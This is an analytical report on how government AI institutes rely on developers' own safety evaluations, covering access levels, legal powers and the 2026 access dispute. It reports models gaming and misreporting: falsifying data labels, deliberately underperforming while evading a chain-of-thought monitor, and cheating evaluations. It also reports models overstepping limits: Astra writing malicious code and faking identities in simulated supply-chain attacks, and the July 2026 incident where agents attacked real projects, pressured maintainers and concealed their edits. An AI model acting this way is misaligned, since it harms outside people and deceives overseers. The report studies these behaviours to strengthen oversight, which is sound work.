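# Government reliance on AI developers' own safety evaluations

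## Who tests frontier AI, and what it means to rely on a developer's results

Several governments run specialist institutes that test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. The institutes run some tests themselves and take much of their other evidence from the companies that build the models. An institute relies on a developer's result when it bases a conclusion on that result after some checking, but without redoing all the work.

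Three kinds of organisation produce evidence about the safety of frontier AI. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models during training and before release. They have versions of the model without safeguards, records of its training, and as much computing time as they choose to use, all of which outsiders rarely have. They publish some of their findings in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Some also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

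Outside evaluators are firms, non-profits and academics. According to Brundage and colleagues, most work from public information and publicly available products. Commissioned evaluators have more access because the developer invites them, with or without pay. A few of these are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access meant to approach an employee's. The contracts are negotiated individually and seldom public, and the developer can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what comes out of it.

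Government institutes are the remaining producers, and they differ a good deal in money and in legal standing.

### The institutes and their powers

The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. Its essay *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the renaming, sets out its role. Staff test how models could be misused in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, how they affect society, whether they can act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards are. The institute counts verifying companies' own claims among the main benefits of independent testing. It also thought the science was too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe.

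The American counterpart has had three names, beginning with the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST dates its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to June 2025. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), posted by the advocacy group ARI on 4 June, dates the announcement to 3 June. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His preferred term is "super intelligence". By 12 October Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That name also appears on the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,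 and on an October document about incidents in training and testing, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST's page does not date the change, but it happened by mid-October 2026, probably because of the order. This report uses CAISI for the centre under both of its later names.

The centre's tasks barely changed with its second renaming. The list on the official page matches, nearly word for word, the one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the conversion into CAISI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also assesses foreign models. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download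 and run. An institute can test such models without anyone's permission, but its tests of an unreleased closed model are limited to what the developer lets it access.

Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, and neither can block a release. By contrast, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can demand information from them and fine them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects these kinds of government bodies across countries. It has published key practices and open questions on measurement but has no authority over any company.

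An institute's budget limits how often it can do without the developer's evidence. The Associated Press reported on 30 November 2026, in a story carried by WSOC-TV, that the US centre gets about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put the British figure near $80 million. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) describes a centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports on the safety of certain models no longer appeared. However, the centre put its name to the incident guidance in October and issued a further draft for comment on 24 November, so it had not stopped publishing entirely.

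The centre has also become less independent of politics, if the reporting is right. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story published by CNA, cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings in deference to industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding. So although an institute's results do not come from the company that wants to sell the model, they still come from an organisation with interests and superiors.

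### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do in some field, regardless of what its developer intends it to do. In the simplest form, testers ask the model a few hundred questions and grade the answers, often using a second model that follows a rubric written by experts. Other evaluations give the model tools and a long task, such as finding a hidden string of text inside a target computer system. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand, sometimes for days. In an uplift study, researchers give some people the model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do. AISI uses all of these methods and warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, since these tests do not resemble the way people use a model.

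Two technical choices, the harness and the elicitation, affect every score. The harness is the software that feeds the model tasks, supplies tools and manages its memory during a test. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance through better prompts, more computing time or extra training. A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it, and the score looks the same in both cases.

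A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model, such as its training to refuse or a filter on its answers, withstand someone trying to get past them. Institutes test safeguards separately from capabilities because a model may be highly capable in biology and still safe to offer to the public if its safeguards hold.

A capability determination is the developer's formal decision on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer has to choose which tests count, how close to the threshold is too close, and what to do when the tests disagree, so an institute can accept every score in a system card and still reject the determination. AISI described a long-term goal of attaching a set of evaluations to each threshold and fixing in advance which results would count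 as crossing it. Without such a rule, the people who make the determination partly decide what counts as crossing the threshold after they have seen the results.

### Four degrees of dependence

An institute can rely on a developer's finding to four different degrees, which are easier to distinguish with an example. In a hypothetical case, a company's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can troubleshoot laboratory work as well as trained biologists. The company gives its new model 200 written questions about failed experiments. The model answers 82 of them (41%) correctly, while biologists answer 55% correctly, so the company determines that the model is below the threshold.

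**Accepting the statement** means treating the system card's "below the threshold" claim as true and basing further work on it. This takes an hour of reading. The institute will notice a problem only if the claim conflicts with something it already knows, such as that a weaker model from another company did better on the same questions.

**Desk review** means judging the written report and its evidence without running the model. It might take two specialists a few days. They can calculate that, with 200 questions, the 95% interval around the model's score is roughly 34% to 48%, so chance in the choice of questions is a poor explanation for the distance to 55%. They can also notice that the model had one attempt at each question and no search tools, although anyone misusing it would have more attempts and a search engine. A good reviewer will find many such gaps between the evidence and the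 conclusion, but cannot find out whether 82 is the right count.

**Reperformance** means independently repeating some or all of the developer's steps. The institute obtains the raw results behind the score (task files, full transcripts, tool logs, settings and individual grades). Its staff read the transcripts and find that in 30 of the 200 cases the harness cut the answer off at a length limit, and that the automatic grader marked all 30 wrong. They rerun those questions with a higher limit and the model gets 18 right. This raises the score to 100 out of 200, or 50%, with an interval of about 43% to 57%. The biologists' 55% lies inside that interval, so the result changes from "below the threshold" to "too close to tell". The work takes perhaps two weeks, secure handling of sensitive transcripts and some access to the model. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of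 AI agents, made a similar point to the Associated Press about systems that book flights, saying that a check on the final booking alone can miss a serious mistake made along the way. Reperformance can still miss flaws in the test's design, because staff who faithfully repeat a test that gave the model no search tool will not learn how it performs with one.

**Independent retest** means measuring the same ability with the institute's own tasks and methods. Here the institute writes new questions, lets the model search and try several times, and recruits its own biologists. The model scores 61% and the biologists 54%. In the desk review, reviewers could only suspect that weak elicitation had lowered the model's score. The retest measures that effect, although some of the rise may come from the change of questions.

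Retesting is also the slowest course. AISI planned its work in three tiers. The first was automated testing, which would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The second, with hand-made elicitation and some expert probing, would take one to two weeks. The third, for the most worrying cases, was expert red teaming and uplift studies over several weeks. AISI's staff called this an ideal they had yet to reach. They also left open whether the quick tests might miss a problem that the slower ones would catch, in which case the slower ones would never be run. Even a retest leaves the institute partly dependent on the developer, which still supplies the model. The institute usually has to take the developer's word that this is the version the public will get.

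Brundage and colleagues propose a related scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of whole companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out deception about anything substantial. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible and described the lowest as the peak of current practice. Their scale grades a complete audit, whereas the four degrees above apply to individual findings and can vary within one company. An institute can retest a company's biology result, for example, but only read its report on persuasion.

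### A test borrowed from auditing

Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to rely on checks already done by a company's internal audit staff. Under ISA 610, the international standard on using internal auditors' work, the outside auditor considers whether those staff are competent, whether their position in the company allows them to be objective, and whether they follow a systematic and disciplined method. The auditor also does more of the work directly where the risk of a serious error is higher or the conclusion takes more judgment. By the same reasoning, an institute reviewing the biology test could leave the counting of correct answers to capable people at the company, with a few spot checks. The institute would have to judge for itself whether 200 written problems stand in for what a would-be attacker needs, because that question takes a great deal of judgment and a wrong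 answer could do serious harm.

The analogy with auditing has an important weakness, because AI evaluation has no settled standard like the published accounting rules that companies must follow and auditors check their accounts against. The centre's guidance on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was still an initial public draft on 24 November 2026 and was open for comment until 22 February. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for companies' dealings with outside assessors "nascent". A developer's team can therefore be competent, honest and disciplined, and follow its own plan exactly, but still have a poor plan, and the institute has no agreed standard to judge that plan against. The criteria from auditing help an institute decide whether the team did what it says it did, but are much less helpful for deciding whether that was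 the right thing to do.

### Why absence is harder to accept than presence

If the company in the invented case had reported 61% and declared the threshold crossed, the institute would have had little reason to spend weeks on a retest. Stronger safeguards and perhaps a later release would have cost the company money, and a finding that runs against the developer's interest is easier to believe. A developer would prefer to find that a dangerous ability is absent, and that preference can affect the result even if nobody cheats, because people tend to look harder for errors in results they dislike.

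Testers can show that a model has an ability by documenting one success well, but to show that it lacks the ability, they have to argue that no better prompt, tool or further training would have brought it out. AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated actor could. Its staff also said that systems might in future be manipulated to fail particular tests.

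A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that half of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that developers' tests miss it in 40% of the models that have it and wrongly report it in 5% of those that do not. Developers then report the ability in 325 models and are right about 300 of them, or 92%. They report its absence in 675 models and are right about 475, or 70%. These percentages depend on how common the ability is. If only 100 of the 1,000 models had it, reports of absence would be right 96% of the time and reports of presence only 57%. The two kinds of error would still have different consequences, because the 45 false alarms would burden companies with safeguards they did not need, while the 40 misses would let companies release models without safeguards that their own policies call for.

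A finding that a model has a capability is therefore easier to accept than a finding that it lacks one, but it still isn't safe to accept without reading the evidence. AISI points out that testers can overestimate a model if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score. A company that sells security tools may also be happy for customers to hear how good its model is at hacking. Many policies have more than one threshold, so a company that announces its model has crossed the lower one is usually also claiming that it has not crossed the higher one. That second claim is a finding that the model lacks a capability, and the company's openness about the first result is not evidence for it.

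The same reasoning applies to safeguards, but here the favourable result for a developer is that nobody got past them. A hundred failed attacks show only that those hundred did not work, and a single success would refute any claim that the safeguards cannot be broken.

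## How an institute combines its own tests with what the developer supplies

Before a major release, an institute typically gets a few days with the model, over a connection the developer controls. It runs its own tests for a few dangers and depends on the developer to report everything else: what went into the training, how the company has used the model internally, and how the model scored on tests the institute has no time to run. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows this division of work in unusual detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK's AISI, and AISI posted its own account on 28 September.

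### From notice to publication

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer has told it the model exists. In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) thought a more sophisticated approach would be to test at intervals: during training, whenever a model passed the previous best, and after release, whenever the developer added tools such as web search. An institute can see new features in a public product for itself, but only the developer knows when a model in training has passed the previous best. In Britain and the United States developers give notice voluntarily and can stop, as the withholding of models from AISI in September 2026 showed. Even when a developer does give notice, the institute has to trust that it has been told about every model that matters, including versions that only the company's staff use.

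An institute usually tests a model on the developer's servers, sending tasks and receiving answers through a remote interface. The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) rarely leave the company. To find out what the model can do, and not just what it will agree to do, the institute needs some of the safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI can disable the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because it is a trusted testing partner. In its Astra tests, it could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

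An institute that tests a model on the developer's server cannot be certain which model it is testing. It has to rely on the developer's assurance that this is the version the public will get, that the filters are off, and that nobody updates the model during testing. After the release, the institute could put some of the same questions to the public version. But that version has its safeguards on, so a lower score might come from either a different model or a working filter.

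Institutes have little time to run their own tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's own plan allowed more time than that for even its lightest tier of testing, including quality checks and reporting. OpenAI gave Apollo three days with Astra. In one simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester with time for only 500 runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no falsified labels. Long hacking tasks leave time for far fewer runs. AISI did 122 when it compared seven models on such tasks in July 2026.

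Apollo tested a version that OpenAI describes as near-final and representative. Testers have to trust that the developer's later changes don't affect their results.

The developer also supplies information, which Charnock and colleagues list as training data, deployment plans, internal test results and details of its safeguards. One of OpenAI's biology tests shows why an institute needs more than a headline score. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print, and OpenAI's warning level is 80%, the score of an expert consensus. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, as does the warning level, so the scores don't establish whether Astra reached it. An institute with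 access to a version that does not refuse could find out by running similar questions on it. The developer's result would show the institute what to test, and the institute's test would supply the missing score. The institute still has to trust that the developer has passed on all the relevant results, including any that reflect badly on the company.

With so little time, the institute runs only a narrow set of its own tests. AISI tested, among other things, how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without writing down any reasoning. AISI estimated that the length of problem Astra solved half the time was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities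 could help a model hide what it is doing. AISI did not finish its tests of monitoring during long tasks with tools, and it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

OpenAI's own tests partly fill that gap. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. This test measured evasion itself, while the institute measured abilities that would help a model evade monitoring. The results are consistent, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate its own, so the combined conclusion is fairly strong.

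Before anything appears in public, the institute reports privately to the developer. AISI's findings inform its daily work with AI companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. For example, AISI found that Astra's interface, which was supposed to return a summary of the model's reasoning, omitted up to 80% of the summaries in long simulated hacking tasks. AISI had intended to use these summaries to monitor its own cyber tests, and it warned that the gap could undermine monitoring that relies on them if it remained in the released product. An institute that reports a fault like this has to trust the developer to fix it before release, unless it gets time to test again.

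The developer then summarises the institute's findings in its system card, and the institute may publish its own account. For Astra, the card came out on 3 September and AISI's post followed 25 days later, so readers saw the developer's version first. The order mattered because the card left out a comparison that changes how AISI's main result looks.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies have no shared terms for how much access a tester had. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it.

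| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suitable for | Standard in the EU Code, as Charnock and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: limited access to internals, such as hidden activations or the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
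| AL3 | White-box: full access to activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results | More innovative processes |

AL1 is called "black-box" access because the tester can't look inside the model, but the tester may still have a version without refusals or one with the filters off. AISI needed no deeper access than this for its published work on Astra, though it may have had more than the "minimal" information that AL1 includes.

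Higher levels of access address specific weaknesses in black-box testing. With grey-box access, a tester can see the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, rather than only the answer it gave. This reduces random variation in the score, which is useful when there is no time for many runs. White-box access lets the tester train the model further on the dangerous task, which is about the best available way to check whether weak elicitation has hidden an ability.

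Charnock and colleagues treat the length of access separately from its level. They found that testers get anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 working days. A tester with full white-box access for three days might well learn less than one with black-box access for a month, so a statement that an institute "had AL3 access" would also need to include the number of days.

Developers have security reasons to resist deeper access. A tester who sees word probabilities can work out technical details of the model, such as its size, that competitors would like to know. A malicious one could use a version without refusals to carry out a cyberattack. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the defence think tank RUSI, sort the risks into seven kinds:

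- model theft
- capability reconstruction
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways around safety measures
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, as when someone steals an evaluator's password
- access persistence, as when an evaluator's account stays open after the job has ended

The project's matrix sets these risks against six types of access, from simple queries to the model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on, and gives each combination a severity rating. A developer can use the matrix to choose precautions in proportion to the access, instead of refusing access altogether. Google, which has an interest in how strict such precautions are, supported the project. The project covered only private evaluators, not government regulators, but most of these risks come from the access itself and would also apply to an institute's staff.

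### What independent testing has added

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. Their joint tests were the first by two governments and set the pattern for later ones. They published pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. With bioinformatics tools, Anthropic's model matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a summary by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. In most cases, publicly available methods also got past the model's safeguards. *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, a profile in the business magazine Raconteur, describes similar cybersecurity risks in both models, and problems with reliability and tools that only o1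 had. The finding on safeguards was probably the more useful one because the developer could work on that weakness, though it mostly confirmed earlier research on other models.

AISI's later result on Astra conflicted with what the developer's own tests suggested. The result concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the reply to every command, so Astra could not reach any real system.

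In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project unrelated to the challenge, although nobody had asked it to attack outsiders. It invented identities to deceive the project's developers and made legitimate contributions first to win their trust. OpenAI reports this behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI changed the instructions to forbid internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

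The better-known figures come from AISI's post. As The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different sets of runs, since AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when the card came out. Because the rate varies so much with the set-up, it is a poor guide to how often Astra would do the same for a customer. The comparison between the two models is more informative, and AISI led with it, writing that Astra does this more often than previous OpenAI models.

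OpenAI had run a similar test and found the opposite order. Its test also gives the model very hard hacking problems and leaves a separate, vulnerable internal server within reach as bait. In the version OpenAI added to the card on 22 September, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into that server in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI included Astra's better alignment among the card's headline findings. However, the card's section on AISI's test gives no figure for Sol, so its readers could not see that Astra had done worse than its predecessor there. An institute that had accepted OpenAI's result without retesting would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this kind of attack.

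AISI's result also has a serious weakness. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it has rightly concluded that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of danger. But the behaviour could still be dangerous, because in earlier security incidents models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted on real systems. When the card came out, AISI did not know how far the suspicion influenced Astra's behaviour. Astra's requests for permission are less ambiguous evidence. It often asked the user before it acted (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated replies, and in some of those cases its reasoning shows that it had recognised the replies as automated.

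It is much harder to judge what the American centre has added, because it has published only a small part of its work. By its own count, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, and it also works in classified settings. In July 2026 it and AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which found that this Chinese model trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. That assessment, like the centre's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, covered an open-weight model. For the closed American models, outsiders can rarely compare the centre's findings with the company's. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that it was unclear what testing standards the centre would use for its new voluntary evaluations. An unpublished test can still inform a minister or lead a company to fix something, but other institutes and the public cannot use it to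 check a system card.

### What stays out of view

Querying a model cannot show an institute how the developer trained it, which can make even a carefully run test unreliable. AISI noted that its figure of 30.9 minutes for Astra's unwritten mathematics might be too high, because the problems could have been in the model's training data. OpenAI could check this much more easily than AISI, which does not hold that data.

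Institutes also see little of how a model is used inside the company, where it can do harm before its release, though embedded evaluators may see more. For Astra, the main evidence comes from OpenAI, which took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, replayed each one up to the last step and let Astra continue. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. No institute could run this test without the company's internal records, and an institute that relied on the result would also be relying on OpenAI's monitor, another AI system, to recognise misbehaviour. AISI can judge such monitors to some extent, because its staff have attacked the internal monitors of several AI companies to find their weaknesses. They published early lessons from that work in July 2026.

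If an institute tests an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through development), its findings may not hold for the released model. Findings from a late checkpoint probably will, but the company has little time left to act on them. AISI's results on Astra appeared in the card on release day, with its warning that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Institutes also keep much of their own work confidential, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, deliberately or not. But this secrecy means that outsiders have to trust the institute much as the institute trusts the developer. Raconteur reported that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations when it had also tested 22 models without naming them. All 22 proved vulnerable in 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Readers could learn from this that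 safeguards were generally weak, but not whether a particular company's claims were true. AISI has since published detailed results for several named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The incident of July 2026

An institute can also get its own tests wrong. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two of its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to reach a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times, with open internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

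In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

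The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They were relying on general monitoring because AISI had no system for watching an evaluation as it ran. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also cut off internal access to the most capable models. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. There had been a warning in April, when an AI agent in an AISI sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one operator and pieced together a timeline of recent research.

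The faults in AISI's measurements matter as much as the breach to anyone using its results to check a developer's. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. AISI thinks this encouraged the misbehaviour, though some agents also misbehaved with correct instructions. The faulty prompt would also have made those runs a poor measure of whether the model could solve the task as intended. One agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The 122 runs were therefore not all independent, and they provided less evidence than 122 independent runs would have. A week before the discovery, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An institute has to look for these faults in its own results, as it would in a developer's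 raw results.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced the security changes it had made to its evaluations and described the remaining work. AISI's incident report set out plans to restrict network access within the cyber ranges, grant internet access only where staff can justify it, monitor evaluations in real time with the power to block actions, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI also began reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

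A pause like this makes an institute more dependent on developers when its own testing is especially needed, because it has to rely on others to run the hardest cyber tests. On 3 September, about five weeks after the incident, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own policy. In the system card, the outside measurements of that ability come from Irregular, a security company, while AISI's contributions concern alignment and monitoring. The pause may not be the reason for this split.

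Tighter controls also make tests less realistic. AISI based its supply-chain test of Astra on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, but simulated everything to remove the danger. The simulation made it hard to know whether Astra believed its targets were real. The agent in the July incident had real internet access, yet when AISI reported on the incident, it still could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were affecting real people.

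## Voluntary agreements and legal powers to demand evidence

AISI could test Astra as closely as it did only because OpenAI agreed. A company can later refuse such tests, and in Britain refusing would break no law. The European Union relies on legal powers instead. The United States has elements of both, because California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report certain things to state officials.

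The table compares these arrangements as of 30 November 2026. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | United Kingdom | US federal government | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand evidence? | Nobody; AISI asks | Nobody; CAISI asks | State officials receive the reports that the law requires | The European Commission |
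| What evidence? | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the developer agrees to | Reports of serious incidents; in California, also summaries of the risks from internal use | Documents, test results, other information needed to assess compliance, and access to the model |
| When? | Usually before release | Before and after release | Incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | By a deadline that the Commission sets |
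| Penalty for refusing | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Does it reach internal results? | If the developer shares them | If the developer shares them | In summary | Yes |
| Does it reach unreleased models? | If the developer shares them | If the developer shares them | In California, through the summaries on internal use | Notice of them, yes; access to them is doubtful |

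### Britain's voluntary agreements

The voluntary agreements usually give AISI access to a model before its release, but each company decides which models to share, for how long, and how much of its own test data to provide. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could give AISI the power to compel companies to share a model.

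Members of Parliament have doubted this arrangement almost from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers promised access to their models before release. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about press reports that the institute could not get some of the models. The government replied that it would consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* adds that ministers also planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, with the stated aim of strengthening its voluntary work with developers. Neither plan had become law by November 2026.

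The voluntary system has still produced a lot of testing. In a parliamentary answer of 28 April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he has also told Reuters that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Both statements may be accurate, but they may be of limited use if AISI has to judge a model it cannot access.

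### The dispute of September and October 2026

Access to American models became less certain during the summer. In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, without first giving it to AISI to test. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

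That month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. He said Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also stressed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships still let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

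This defence is reasonable if the aim is to tell ministers roughly what the best models can do. If two companies' models are about equally good at hacking, testing one gives some evidence about the other. The defence is much weaker if the aim is to check a company's finding about its own model, because safeguards and model behaviour differ between companies. AISI's tests of Astra could not show whether the protections on Mythos 5.1 would hold, or whether Anthropic had drawn the right conclusion from its own results.

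On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The stated reason, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Neither company publicly confirmed that it had complied. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* called the news a second blow to AISI within a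 month.

It remains unclear whether the White House also caused the decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that it did. But Anthropic had launched the model more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and the company gave no detailed explanation. A senior American official told Politico that the policy had applied to every new frontier model, which would include Mythos 5.1. The request concerned who should test first, so AISI could still have received Astra before its release. AISI's test of Astra in late August is therefore consistent with the policy, but only if American testers had already seen that model. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because a British law that binds Anthropic would not bind the White House.

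The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, by then AI minister. The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* describes several weeks of earlier talks, some at a gathering of developers that the King hosted in Scotland. The Indian Express reported Narayan as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

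His announcement named only one model, a Google model, although the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The claim that access to those two companies' models had returned therefore rests mainly on The Telegraph's report and his general statement about the latest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's story and The Telegraph's. If it began with the launch of Mythos 5.1 and ended with Narayan's speech, it lasted 41 days. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even a 17-day interruption can outlast the whole period for testing before a release. During an interruption, AISI can only do a desk review of what the company has published.

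### British policy since the dispute

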